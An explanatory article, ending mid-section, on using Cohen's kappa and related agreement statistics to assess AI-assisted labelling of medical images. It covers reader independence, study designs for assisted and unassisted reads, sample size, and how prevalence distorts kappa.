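# Cohen's kappa and other agreement statistics for AI-assisted labelling of disputed medical images

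## What kappa measures when there is no agreed answer

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree, beyond what chance would produce, when they sort the same items into categories. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960, and medical researchers now routinely use it to decide whether a set of labels is good enough to rely on. In medical imaging, the items are X-rays, scans, retinal photographs or tissue slides, and the label may be as simple as "fracture" or "no fracture". A reader is anyone who labels images, whether a specialist, a trainee or a lay annotator. One of the raters is now often an AI system, which complicates matters because readers can sometimes see its label before they give their own. A reader's label is called assisted if the reader had already seen the AI's label for that image, and unassisted otherwise.

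For some images, a biopsy, an operation or the later course of the illness eventually shows what was there, but for many others the best evidence available is the opinion of qualified people. A single opinion is weak evidence, so research teams collect several. In *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* (2026), two readers labelled each radiograph without seeing each other's findings or the AI's, and a third radiologist decided the 4.74% of cases on which they differed.

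That figure is low partly because the team counted two readers as agreeing if both named the same finding anywhere in the examination. Harder tasks produce much more disagreement. In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging* (2026), specialists outlined individual lesions on photographs of the back of the eye. On average, more than a third of the marked lesions were marked by one senior retina specialist but by neither of the other two annotators. Even when annotators found the same lesion, they disagreed on half of the pixels.

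### Why qualified readers differ

Researchers have documented large differences between readers of radiological images since the 1940s, and the variation between readers can exceed the variation between images, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025). Part of the variation between readers comes from perception, as when one reader sees a faint line and another does not. Part comes from how they use the scale, since two people can see the same thing and still disagree about whether to score it "2" or "3".

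Many yes-or-no findings depend on where readers set a threshold on a continuum. Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, give the example of pneumoconiosis, a dust disease of the lungs that shows on a chest radiograph as many small opacities. Written criteria help, but readers still differ on how many opacities make a lung abnormal. Hospitals may also differ in the thresholds they use. *Targeted biopsy with or without systematic biopsy in PI-RADS-stratified prostate biopsy* (2026) cites multicentre research on PI-RADS, a five-point scale of suspicion for prostate cancer on MRI, in which the probability of a score of 4 or 5 varied two-fold between centres.

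Experience does not eliminate disagreement. In *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage* (2026), three raters judged photographs taken by patients, many badly lit or framed. The rater who came closest to the consensus was a graduate student. The paper's explanation is that experienced clinicians may rely on an overall impression, whereas someone who sticks to the written guideline varies less. A single rater can also be inconsistent. In *The Meaning of Kappa* (1996), Guggenmoos-Holzmann describes a pathologist who assessed 70 prostate biopsies three times each, in random order, and did not always reach the same verdict on the same biopsy.

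### Labels that repeat and labels that are right

Labels are reliable if another qualified reader, or the same reader a month later, would give much the same ones, and valid if they are correct. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), treat reliability as a precondition for showing validity. If raters contradict each other, either some of them are wrong or the categories do not suit the material. But agreement does not prove that labels are valid, because two raters can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

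The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) likewise notes that two tests "could agree and both be wrong". Low agreement is just as ambiguous, because a new test will often disagree with the old one whether it is better or worse. To find out which, one needs a reference standard, meaning labels that the study treats as correct when it scores accuracy. The bowel-preparation student's closeness to the consensus shows the difficulty on a small scale, because the student's own vote helped to make the consensus.

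### Building kappa from a table

Take 1,000 images that an AI and an unassisted reader have each labelled positive or negative for some finding. The counts are invented.

| | Reader: positive | Reader: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI: positive** | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| **AI: negative** | 30 | 850 | 880 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The two give the same label to 70 + 850 = 920 images, so observed agreement is 0.92. A worthless program that calls every image negative would agree with this reader on almost as many, 900 of the 1,000. In general, raters who favour the same label will often agree by chance. According to the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, two raters who each call 80% of cases positive, and who otherwise label at random, will agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

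Cohen's remedy was to subtract the agreement one would expect if the two raters kept their own rates of each label but labelled without relation to each other. This is chance agreement. The AI calls 12% of the images positive and the reader 10%, so they would both say "positive" on 0.12 × 0.10 = 0.012 of the images and both say "negative" on 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.792. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.804. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that could have occurred:

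kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.116 / 0.196 ≈ 0.59

Kappa can also be calculated from disagreements. The table contains 80, compared with 196 expected by chance, and 1 − 80/196 is again 0.59. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, agreement at the chance level gives 0, and anything worse than chance gives a negative value. The program that calls everything negative scores 0. On a popular scale, 0.59 counts as "moderate" agreement, though the same two raters can get a different kappa in a population where the finding is rarer or more common.

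This arithmetic doesn't depend on whether any image actually shows the finding. Suppose first that the reader is always right. Then 100 images show the finding, and the AI catches 70 of them. Sensitivity, the share of images with the finding that a rater calls positive, is 100% for the reader and 70% for the AI. Now suppose that another 100 images, all among the 850 that both raters called negative, show the finding too faintly for either to notice. With 200 images showing the finding, the reader's sensitivity falls to 50% and the AI's to 35%. The counts in the table haven't changed, so kappa is still 0.59.

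### What "chance" means here

The word "chance" suggests raters tossing coins, and statisticians have objected to it. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a textbook chapter by the statistician Kilem Gwet, includes the objection that Cohen's chance term is a probability of agreement only if the ratings are independent. Ratings by two competent raters looking at the same images are not independent. The objection to the name is fair, since nobody has observed 804 lucky agreements. It is a weaker objection to using kappa as a comparison with a benchmark, provided that people remember that the benchmark describes an imaginary pair of raters.

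Guggenmoos-Holzmann's paper shows the assumptions needed to treat "chance" agreement as literal guessing. Suppose a rater has a firm view on some images and guesses on the rest. Kappa then equals the share of images on which the rater has a firm view, but only if the guesses are positive as often as the firm views are. In a worked example, a clinician reads 100 ultrasound scans twice and gives the same answer on 88, for a kappa of 0.61. If one in three guesses is positive, the same 88 agreements imply that the share of scans with a firm view is 0.73.

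At least three readings of each image are needed to settle which assumption about guessing is right. For the pathologist's 70 biopsies, the version of kappa for repeated ratings was 0.79, but Guggenmoos-Holzmann estimated the share of firm verdicts at 0.65 when she let the data determine the rate of positive guesses. That estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.20, but the model with Cohen's assumption fitted the data significantly worse, so it is risky to read kappa as "the proportion of labels that are not guesswork".

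### Ordered grades and more than two raters

Many imaging labels are grades, such as none, mild, moderate and severe. Plain kappa treats confusing mild with moderate as just as serious as confusing none with severe. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version that allows partial credit. The researcher gives each pair of grades a weight for how serious it is to confuse them, divides the average observed weight by the average expected by chance, and subtracts the result from one.

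With linear weights, the penalty for a disagreement grows with the number of steps between the two grades, and with quadratic weights it grows with the square of that number. On a four-grade scale, a one-step disagreement therefore receives a third of the maximum penalty under linear weights and a ninth under quadratic weights. The choice affects the value of kappa, which is a good reason to fix the weights before collecting data.

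Fleiss' kappa handles several raters by counting the pairs of raters who agree on each image. If two out of three readers call an image positive, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the image's agreement is one third. Artstein and Poesio explain that, despite its name, Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi, an older coefficient, rather than Cohen's kappa. Scott's pi computes chance agreement from a single pooled rate of each label instead of a separate rate for each rater. For the table of 1,000 images the difference is trivial (0.591 for pi against 0.592 for Cohen's kappa), but it grows as the raters' positive rates differ more.

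Fleiss' kappa can be very high when the task is easy. *Who labels best?* (2026) compared radiologists, rule-based software and language models as labellers, and eight radiologists reached a kappa of 0.985 on 120 CT reports. They were labelling written reports, so they did not have to do the hard part, which is interpreting the scan.

Fleiss' kappa also needs the same number of labels for every image. Large labelling projects often cannot meet this requirement because each reader sees only part of the archive. Krippendorff's alpha allows missing labels and any number of raters, and it can weight disagreements by their seriousness. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For two raters and two categories with no missing labels, it is almost identical to Scott's pi. Geijer and colleagues note the drawback that alpha does not distinguish a reader who is systematically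 stricter from readers who differ at random.

### Three meanings of "independent"

All of these coefficients come with talk of independent raters, and the word has three meanings that are easy to confuse.

In the everyday sense, raters are independent if they work without consulting each other. Cohen made this a condition of kappa in 1960. Banerjee and colleagues' summary says that his two raters "operate independently". This independence is part of how a study was run, so a team can report it. Kottner, Audigé, Brorson and colleagues (2011), in the *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement*, ask researchers to state whether raters worked this way. Sim and Wright, in *The kappa statistic in reliability studies* (2005), list non-independent ratings among the factors that can affect the size of kappa.

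Raters' errors can also be independent, meaning that, given an image's true label, a mistake by one rater does not make a mistake by the other more likely. Having raters work separately does not guarantee this. Everyone is more likely to misjudge an image near the line between normal and abnormal than an obvious one, so raters tend to make errors on the same images, and kappa counts a shared mistake as agreement. Banerjee and colleagues report an argument that kappa is inappropriate for findings where errors cluster in this way. That would rule out its use in much of radiology, but researchers have continued to use it there.

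The third meaning is statistical independence, which the formula for chance agreement assumes. Two raters' labels are independent in this sense when the share of images that both call positive equals the product of their two positive rates. Nobody wants this in real labels, because kappa would then be zero.

Two raters' labels can be strongly related even when their errors are unrelated, because both raters are responding to what is in the images. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show a finding, and each rater catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 66 positives, compared with about 16 if their labels were statistically independent, and kappa will be 0.46. If they instead make exactly the same errors, kappa will be 1, although neither rater will be any more accurate.

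Visible AI suggestions by design prevent raters from being independent in the everyday sense, because a reader who has seen the AI's label has consulted the other rater. Whether their errors become more closely related depends on what the reader does next. Some readers will look again and find a fracture they had missed, and some will adopt the AI's mistake. Kappa's chance term also uses independence, but only as a benchmark for calculating expected agreement, so the labels don't have to meet it. Software calculates kappa for assisted labels just as it does for unassisted ones, with no warning that Cohen's condition of raters working independently has failed.

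The FDA guidance warns against a related practice, comparing a new test with a procedure that already uses the new test's result. Such a comparison tends to overstate agreement. The warning concerns sequences of diagnostic tests, but it applies naturally to an AI and a reader who has just seen the AI's answer. It also applies to agreement between two readers who never speak to each other, if both see the same AI suggestions. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 per examination when they had the AI's help. They may have agreed more because the AI helped them see what was there, or because they were deferring to the same source. It is therefore unclear whether a high value shows that AI-assisted labels are reliable.

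## Planning the readings: who labels which images and who sees the AI's label

Once readers have seen the AI's suggestions, no calculation can recover the labels they would have given on their own. A team that wants to know whether the AI helped its readers or merely swayed them therefore has to plan for that before the first reading. Mistakes in the wording of the labels, the choice of images or the number of readers are also hard to fix afterwards.

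### Defining the labels

*Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme* (Li, Pehrson and colleagues, 2022) tested a set of chest X-ray labels in Copenhagen as an early step in building an AI system. Six radiologists labelled the same 100 X-rays without discussing them. Two were novices, two had intermediate experience and two had more than ten years' experience. The labels formed a tree, so a reader who saw a whiter patch of lung could choose the broad label "decreased translucency", the narrower "infiltrate" or the still narrower "infection".

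The readers sometimes used different names for the same finding. On one X-ray, a novice chose "decreased translucency", an intermediate reader chose "infiltrate" and an experienced one chose "infection". The experienced radiologists used "infection" on 30 and 13 of the X-rays and never used "decreased translucency". The novices used "infection" on 0 and 2, and "decreased translucency" on 51 and 31.

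Li and colleagues calculated the positive agreement for each label, roughly the probability that another reader applies the label when one reader does. It was 0.61 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and 0.53 for pneumothorax (air around the lung), but only 0.11 for infection. They concluded that readers may agree more on descriptive labels (what is visible) than on interpretive labels (what caused it). Agreement on infection was probably low partly because doctors usually also use symptoms and blood tests to diagnose it, and these readers had no clinical information.

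*Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis* reports a similar pattern, using intraclass correlation, a relative of kappa. Agreement was about 0.3 on whether a child's X-ray was consistent with tuberculosis, but about 0.6 or more on pleural effusion and on opacities in the air sacs. Descriptive labels don't always produce high agreement, though. Agreement on enlarged lymph nodes was below 0.3, and in Copenhagen positive agreement on blunting of the sharp corner between ribs and diaphragm was only 0.25.

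Merging labels also raises agreement. Positive agreement for "infiltrate" rose from 0.34 to 0.50 when its sub-categories were included. Part of that gain is automatic, because readers who chose different sub-categories now count as agreeing. The merged label may also be less useful to a doctor.

The written definitions also need to cover borderline cases. The Copenhagen instructions did not distinguish two forms of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and one radiologist marked it on 50 X-rays while the others marked it on 9 to 25. A team should also decide whether readers must agree on location. Li and colleagues counted only whether a reader had used a label on an X-ray, so two readers could agree on "infiltrate" while pointing at different parts of the lung. Practice readings can expose such gaps. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), non-binding guidance on software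 that marks suspicious areas in images, recommends practising on cases outside the test set.

### Choosing the images

The simplest sample is consecutive, meaning every eligible examination from each hospital over some period. It resembles ordinary practice, but if the finding is rare, the sample will contain few positives, and readers may agree mostly that the finding is absent. This happened in *Clinicians’ Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays* (Pehrson, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used 100 X-rays chosen mainly for lung findings to study labels for everything else, such as fractures and enlarged hearts. Average agreement was 0.87 on a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement in advance, and the paper calls the labels consistent and reliable, but average positive agreement was only 0.25.

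Enrichment, or deliberately adding positive images, solves that problem but creates others. FDA allows it but warns of "context bias", in which readers who notice that the finding is unusually common may start to read differently. Teams can also enrich a sample with difficult images. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs and favoured images on which earlier experts had disagreed. This made sense for a study of the AI's influence, because readers are easier to influence when they are unsure, but the resulting kappa is a poor guide to agreement on routine images. Teams can also make the opposite error of picking only high-quality cases, a risk noted in *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*. FDA also advises against selecting cases by how well the software performs on them.

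Thompson and Walter (1988), in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, argue that researchers should measure reliability in a population where the finding is about as common as where the labels will be used, because kappa depends strongly on prevalence. An enriched sample can approximate this if the team records how it sampled. Suppose 5% of a hospital's X-rays have a positive original report, and a team samples 100 of those and 100 of the rest. The counts below are invented.

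| | Both readers positive | Readers disagree | Both readers negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive report (100)** | 80 | 14 | 6 |
| **Negative report (100)** | 2 | 8 | 90 |

If the disagreements split evenly between the two readers, kappa for the 200 images is 0.78. Weighting the first row by 5% and the second by 95%, to match the hospital, gives 0.54, which is the relevant figure for labels that will cover the hospital's whole archive. Weighting cannot correct for context bias, though, because it assumes that readers would have labelled each image the same way in ordinary practice.

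*Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* (Quinn, Tryposkiadis and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 79 agreement studies and found that 55 included only patients with the condition being studied. Such a sample may be fine for measuring tumours, but it cannot show how often readers agree that there is no tumour.

### Deciding who sees the AI's label

A study can produce four comparisons, and each answers a different question.

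| | Unassisted labels | Assisted labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader with reader** | How closely do people reproduce each other's labels? | How uniform are the labels once readers share the AI's suggestions? |
| **AI with reader** | How closely does the AI match readers it has not influenced? | How often do readers end up with the AI's label, for whatever reason? |

Only the unassisted comparisons meet Cohen's condition that raters work separately. The assisted comparisons are still worth calculating if the labels that will be used are made with the AI's help, because they measure agreement between labels made that way. A single kappa that pools assisted and unassisted labels can't be used to answer any of the four questions. There are three main ways to collect the labels.

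With **separate arms**, one group of readers sees the AI's labels and another does not. Nobody reads an image twice, so memory is not a problem, and the study yields all four comparisons. But the groups contain different people, and with few readers, differences between them can be mistaken for an effect of the AI. Fogliato and colleagues had 11 readers in one arm and 8 in the other, and balanced the arms by years of experience. Both arms saw the AI's labels, one from the start and the other after recording a provisional label, so comparing them tests when readers see the AI's labels, not whether they see them. Separate arms also cannot show which labels a particular reader would have changed.

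In a **crossover** design, the same readers label the same images with and without the AI, in two sessions separated by a "washout" period so that they can forget the images. This keeps differences between readers from affecting the comparison. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, 16 readers each received 30 of 480 prostate MRI cases. They read half of their cases with the AI and half without, then swapped the halves four weeks later. Since 16 × 30 is 480, it seems that only one reader saw each case. That is enough to compare accuracy with and without the AI, but kappa between readers requires at least two readers per image.

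Swapping the session order matters because readers may be more practised or more bored in the second session. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, all three radiologists did the assisted session first, so any effect of session order can't be separated from the effect of assistance.

The washout needs to be long enough for readers to forget the images. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, cite experiments in which readers recognised images slightly better than chance after gaps of up to a few days, and one in which a gap of 50 days eliminated conscious memory. The FDA recommends at least four weeks, but studies have often used less. The median gap was 14 days among the 68 experiments Haygood and colleagues examined for memory bias. Nuutinen and Leskelä (2023), in *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of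 clinicians*, found washouts ranging from hours to two months in studies of AI assistance.

Balancing the order of the sessions can cancel the effect of memory on an average difference in accuracy, but some of the "unassisted" labels may still be influenced by the AI. A reader who does the AI session first has already seen the AI's label for an image when reading it "without AI" a month later. It is therefore safer to calculate the unassisted kappas from first-session labels alone, and then check whether kappas from the second-session labels differ.

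In a crossover, labels also change because readers are not perfectly consistent. A reader who repeats 95% of their own labels will change 50 out of 1,000 between sessions with no AI involved. With only two categories, a reader who first disagreed with the AI and then changes their label will always end up agreeing with it, which will look like persuasion. Having readers label some images twice before they see any AI output shows how often to expect these changes without AI.

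In a label-then-reveal design, the reader records a label, the software locks it and shows the AI's label, and the reader then gives a final label. Each image gets an unassisted and an assisted label in one sitting, and the team can see each change as it happens. The reader is supposed to remember the image, so memory is not a source of bias.

But the final label may differ from the one the reader would have given with the AI's label visible from the start, because people can be reluctant to abandon an answer they have already recorded. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, readers who worked this way changed only about 5% of the labels on which they first disagreed with the AI. The reader also looks at the image a second time, and might have spotted a missed fracture then without the AI. Repeating the second look without the AI on a random subset of images would separate the effect of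 the AI from the effect of looking again.

The FDA is also concerned that readers may report too few findings on the first reading because they know help is coming. It suggests choosing some images at random for unassisted reading only, and telling the reader which ones only after the first label, so that any first label might be the final one. The choice should differ between readers so that every image still gets assisted labels from somebody.

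Teams can combine designs. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read each chest X-ray unassisted and then assisted, and repeated this a month later with a differently tuned version of the software. Each radiologist therefore read each image twice without the software, though the second time was after seeing its output.

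For most labelling projects, the best default is to have readers record a first label before they see the AI's, which preserves an unassisted label for every image with little extra work. Fogliato and colleagues did not find that this slowed readers, though their study was small. If readers will see the AI's label from the start in actual use, the team also needs a separate arm or a crossover to measure the effect of showing it that early.

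### Checking what the AI learned from

An AI trained on a reader's labels will tend to copy that reader's habits, including the mistakes. If the same reader also labels images for the study, the AI will probably agree with them more than with an equally skilled reader whose labels it wasn't trained on. This can happen even if the reader never sees the AI's output, so unassisted labels do not guarantee that the AI's errors and the reader's are unrelated.

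This overlap is common where a company or hospital builds its own system. Fogliato and colleagues first selected 24 radiologists, half of whom had been labelling X-rays for their employer's machine-learning work. Of the 19 who finished the study, 8 had done this labelling. The researchers balanced this experience between the arms and allowed for it in their analysis. A team that cannot find new readers can at least report kappa between the AI and readers separately for those who supplied training labels and those who did not.

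Test images can also overlap with those used to develop the software, and FDA asks that the two sets be independent. Two X-rays of the same patient a week apart may be nearly identical, so removing duplicate files is not enough. Even with no patients in common, images from the same repository share scanners and local reporting customs, so agreement measured on them may not carry over to another hospital. Developers can also gradually tune the software to a test set that they use repeatedly.

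The team should also fix the version of the AI and the threshold at which its score becomes a positive label before seeing the readers' labels. Otherwise, the team could pick whichever threshold gives the best kappa. Fogliato and colleagues used 0.6, the company's existing threshold.

The people who set the reference standard also need to be separate from the readers. The FDA recommends this so that no reader is scored partly against their own vote, as the bowel-preparation student was.

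### How many images and how many readers

Kappa from a sample of images is an estimate, and its standard error indicates how much it would vary from sample to sample. A common approximation, which *Modified T2 Statistics for Improved Detection of Aided Cortical Auditory Evoked Potentials* applies to hearing tests, is:

standard error = √[observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / number of images] / (1 − chance agreement)

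The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of kappa. Suppose two readers agree on 82% of 200 images. The numerator of the standard error is then √(0.82 × 0.18 / 200) ≈ 0.027. If both readers call half of the images positive, chance agreement is 0.50, the standard error is 0.027 / 0.50 ≈ 0.054, and kappa is 0.64 ± 0.11. If both call 18% positive, chance agreement is about 0.70, the standard error rises to 0.092, and kappa is 0.39 ± 0.18. Narrowing that interval to ± 0.11 would take about 570 images.

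Many studies are much smaller than this. The median in Quinn and colleagues' review was 47 patients and 4 readers, and only about one study in seven justified its sample size. With 47 images and the same 18% positive rates, the interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.76, or from near-chance to fairly good agreement.

For a rare finding, the number of positives matters more than the number of images. If two readers each call five images positive but agree on only two of them, the interval is about ± 0.48 whether the set contains 200 images or 20,000. AgreeStat's *Cohen's Kappa Paradoxes Make Sample Size Calculation Impossible* notes that, for two raters, some pattern of ratings gives a standard error of about 0.31 however many images a team adds. The title goes too far, because the standard error does shrink if the proportion of positives stays steady as images are added. But a team still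 has to plan for enough positives, which may mean enriching the set with them.

Campagna, Lauri and colleagues (2024), in *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, used a published table to set their sample size at 59 scans, for a test of whether kappa exceeded 0.50. In the first round, one reader called five scans positive and another called four. If all four were among the first reader's five, kappa would be 0.88. It would fall to 0.64 with three in common and 0.40 with two. A conclusion that depends this heavily on one or two scans is fragile, even when a power calculation supports the total number of scans.

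The formula is good enough for planning but can be unreliable in small samples. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) reports an interval of 0.66 to 1.17 for 58 dogs' eyes, although kappa cannot exceed 1. Bootstrapping avoids this. From a set of 200 images, a computer draws 200 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some images appear several times and others not at all. It calculates kappa for that sample and repeats the process, say, 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

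When images are resampled to calculate a confidence interval, all the readers' labels for an image must stay together. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, tested an older procedure for Krippendorff's alpha that doesn't keep them together and also holds expected disagreement fixed. Its "95%" intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. Keeping the labels together raised this to close to 95%, especially with 200 images. The usual formula for Fleiss' kappa gave intervals that missed the true value too often, even with 1,000 images.

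If some patients contribute several images, the computer should draw patients rather than images. Kowalska and colleagues warn that two eyes from one animal tend to resemble each other, so treating them as unrelated makes the interval too narrow. The same applies to repeat X-rays of one person.

Resampling the images shows how kappa might change if the same people read other images, but not how it might change with other readers. With only two readers, no number of images can show how a third would label them. None of the 29 studies that Nuutinen and Leskelä reviewed explained how it had chosen its number of expert readers. Most had between 2 and 16, and the review cites a recommendation of 10 to 15.

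Having every reader label every image gives the most statistical power for a given number of images, but it takes many readings. Ten readers labelling 500 images in each of two sessions make 10,000 readings. Giving each image to a few readers from a larger pool allows more readers and more images for the same number of readings. The team should then assign images at random and use a coefficient that can handle missing labels. When Zapf and colleagues deleted half the labels at random, Fleiss' kappa, which had to be calculated without the incomplete images, was off by more than 20%, while Krippendorff's alpha barely changed.

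## How prevalence changes kappa

Two readers who agree on 82% of images can have a kappa of 0.64, 0.39 or 0.07, depending on how common the finding is, even if their accuracy stays the same. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prevalence of the finding in the images it came from. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether this is a fault in kappa or people expect the wrong thing of it.

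### Calculating kappa from accuracy

To isolate the effect of prevalence, suppose that two raters have the same sensitivity and the same specificity, and that neither changes with prevalence. Suppose also that their errors are unrelated among images with the same true label.

Each rater's positive rate, P, includes both true positives and false alarms:

P = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

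Suppose two raters each call a share P of the images positive. If their labels were independent, both would call the same image positive in a share P² of cases. The actual share is higher by some amount d, because both raters are responding to what is in the images. Since each rater's positive rate is fixed, every extra image that both call positive means one more that both call negative, so observed agreement exceeds chance agreement by 2d. Chance agreement is P² + (1 − P)², so observed agreement can exceed it by at most 2P(1 − P). Kappa is the actual excess divided by this maximum, or d / [P(1 − P)].

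Both raters will call an image positive with probability sensitivity² if it shows the finding, and (1 − specificity)² if it does not. Averaging these over all the images and subtracting P² gives d, which simplifies to the top line of this formula:

kappa = prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / [P × (1 − P)]

With sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and a prevalence of 10%, P is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The numerator is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8² = 0.0576, the denominator is 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.1476, and kappa is 0.39. Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, calculated kappa for these raters at a range of prevalences. The table below gives some of those values, with counts added for 1,000 images.

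| Prevalence | Each rater's positives | Both positive | Raters disagree | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 500 | 410 | 180 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| **20%** | 260 | 170 | 180 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| **10%** | 180 | 90 | 180 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| **5%** | 140 | 50 | 180 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| **1%** | 108 | 18 | 180 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

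The raters disagree on 180 images in every row, but the number of images they both call positive changes. At 1% prevalence, only 10 of the 1,000 images show the finding. Each rater catches 9 of those but also calls 99 normal images positive. Even among the 18 images that both raters call positive, about 10 are normal.

Bland, in *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, gives the same formula for raters whose sensitivity equals their specificity. Kappa is then highest at 50% prevalence and falls equally on either side, so these raters would also score 0.39 if 90% of images showed the finding. Bland says the low values at extreme prevalences cause "grief for a lot of users".

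Many findings don't follow this symmetrical pattern, because readers often have higher specificity than sensitivity. If sensitivity stays at 0.90 but specificity rises to 0.99, kappa is 0.80 at 50% prevalence, peaks at 0.83 when prevalence is about 25%, and is still 0.80 at 10%. It then drops to 0.73 at 5% and 0.42 at 1%. Kappa falls steeply when the finding is so rare that false alarms are about as numerous as true positives. If raters never raised false alarms and had a sensitivity of 0.90, kappa would stay at about 0.90 however rare the finding became.

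This helps to explain why, as Guggenmoos-Holzmann notes, researchers have sometimes found large kappas for very rare conditions. She argued that kappa doesn't have to be low at extreme prevalence, and that the shape of the curve depends on how one assumes raters make errors. In her model, raters either have a firm view or guess, and the share of images on which a rater has a firm view changes linearly with prevalence. So kappa could be high at a prevalence of 1% for a pacemaker, which hardly anyone would see where there was none, but probably not for a faint nodule.

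Observed agreement can also change with prevalence. *Kappa and Rater Accuracy* uses a probability model in which observed agreement depends only on the raters' accuracy and the number of categories, as in the table. But with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, kappa falls as prevalence drops from 50% to 1%, while observed agreement rises from 0.90 to 0.98 because normal images become more common and the raters are better at recognising them.

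### High agreement, low kappa

Most later criticism of kappa starts from two results that Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990 and considered paradoxes. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, summarise the first as a low kappa despite high observed agreement when both raters put most items in the same category. Geijer and colleagues, writing for radiologists 35 years after Feinstein and Cicchetti, still call this highly contradictory.

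*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, BMJ, 2013) discusses an example in which two rheumatologists compared pairs of radiographs from 46 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to judge whether joint damage had progressed. They did this once with each pair in chronological order and once without knowing which radiograph came first. Observed agreement was higher when they knew the order, but kappa was higher when they did not.

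The original study did not publish the full counts, so de Vet and colleagues invented some that resemble its results and make observed agreement exactly equal.

| | Both: progression | Raters disagree | Both: no progression | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Order known** | 33 | 8 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| **Order unknown** | 13 | 8 | 25 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

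The rheumatologists agree on 38 of 46 patients whether or not they know the order. They report progression in 80% of patients when they know it and in 37% when they don't. Kappa is lower when they know the order because 80% is further from an even split, which raises chance agreement.

The true prevalence did not change in this example, because the patients were the same, although people often use examples like it to illustrate the effect of prevalence. The readers changed how often they said "progression". De Vet and colleagues suggest that the rheumatologists counted smaller differences as progression when they knew the order. They may have been right, since knowing which radiograph is older could help a reader recognise real damage, or they may have been seeing the worsening they expected. The difference between 0.45 and 0.63 does not show which explanation is correct. A team that wants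 to know which way of reading gives better labels would need evidence from outside the table, such as later radiographs.

### A higher kappa for raters who differ more

The second paradox concerns raters who use the positive label at different rates. In Gwet's example, two pairs of raters each label 100 subjects and agree on 60.

| | Both positive | Only A positive | Only B positive | Both negative | A's positive rate | B's positive rate | Chance agreement | Kappa |
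|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First pair** | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 70% | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| **Second pair** | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 60% | 30% | 0.46 | 0.26 |

The second pair differ much more in how often they say "positive", yet they have twice the kappa. Gwet thinks most researchers would want the first pair to score higher. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves that, for a fixed observed agreement, kappa is lower for raters with similar rates of "positive" labels than for raters with different rates. This is because raters with different rates have lower chance agreement, so the same observed agreement exceeds it by more.

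The higher score has some justification, though. In the second pair, rater A calls 60 subjects positive and rater B calls 30, so they must disagree on at least 30, and they actually disagree on 40. Nearly all of B's positives are also A's, which suggests that the two see much the same thing but B requires stronger evidence. The first pair also disagree on 40 subjects, but they could have disagreed on as few as 10, and a difference in strictness can't explain most of their disagreements. Agreeing on a threshold might therefore fix most of the second pair's disagreements but would fix few of the first pair's.

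Banerjee and colleagues report a criticism that kappa combines two kinds of disagreement, differences in how often raters say "positive" and differences in how they rank the items. They recommend starting any analysis of agreement by comparing how often each rater uses each label. This is good advice because a difference in rates is often the easiest problem to correct, and kappa alone isn't enough to detect it.

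### Byrt's prevalence and bias indices

In 1993 Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed two figures to report alongside kappa. Both come from the table of counts:

prevalence index = (images both call positive − images both call negative) / all images

bias index = (images only A calls positive − images only B calls positive) / all images

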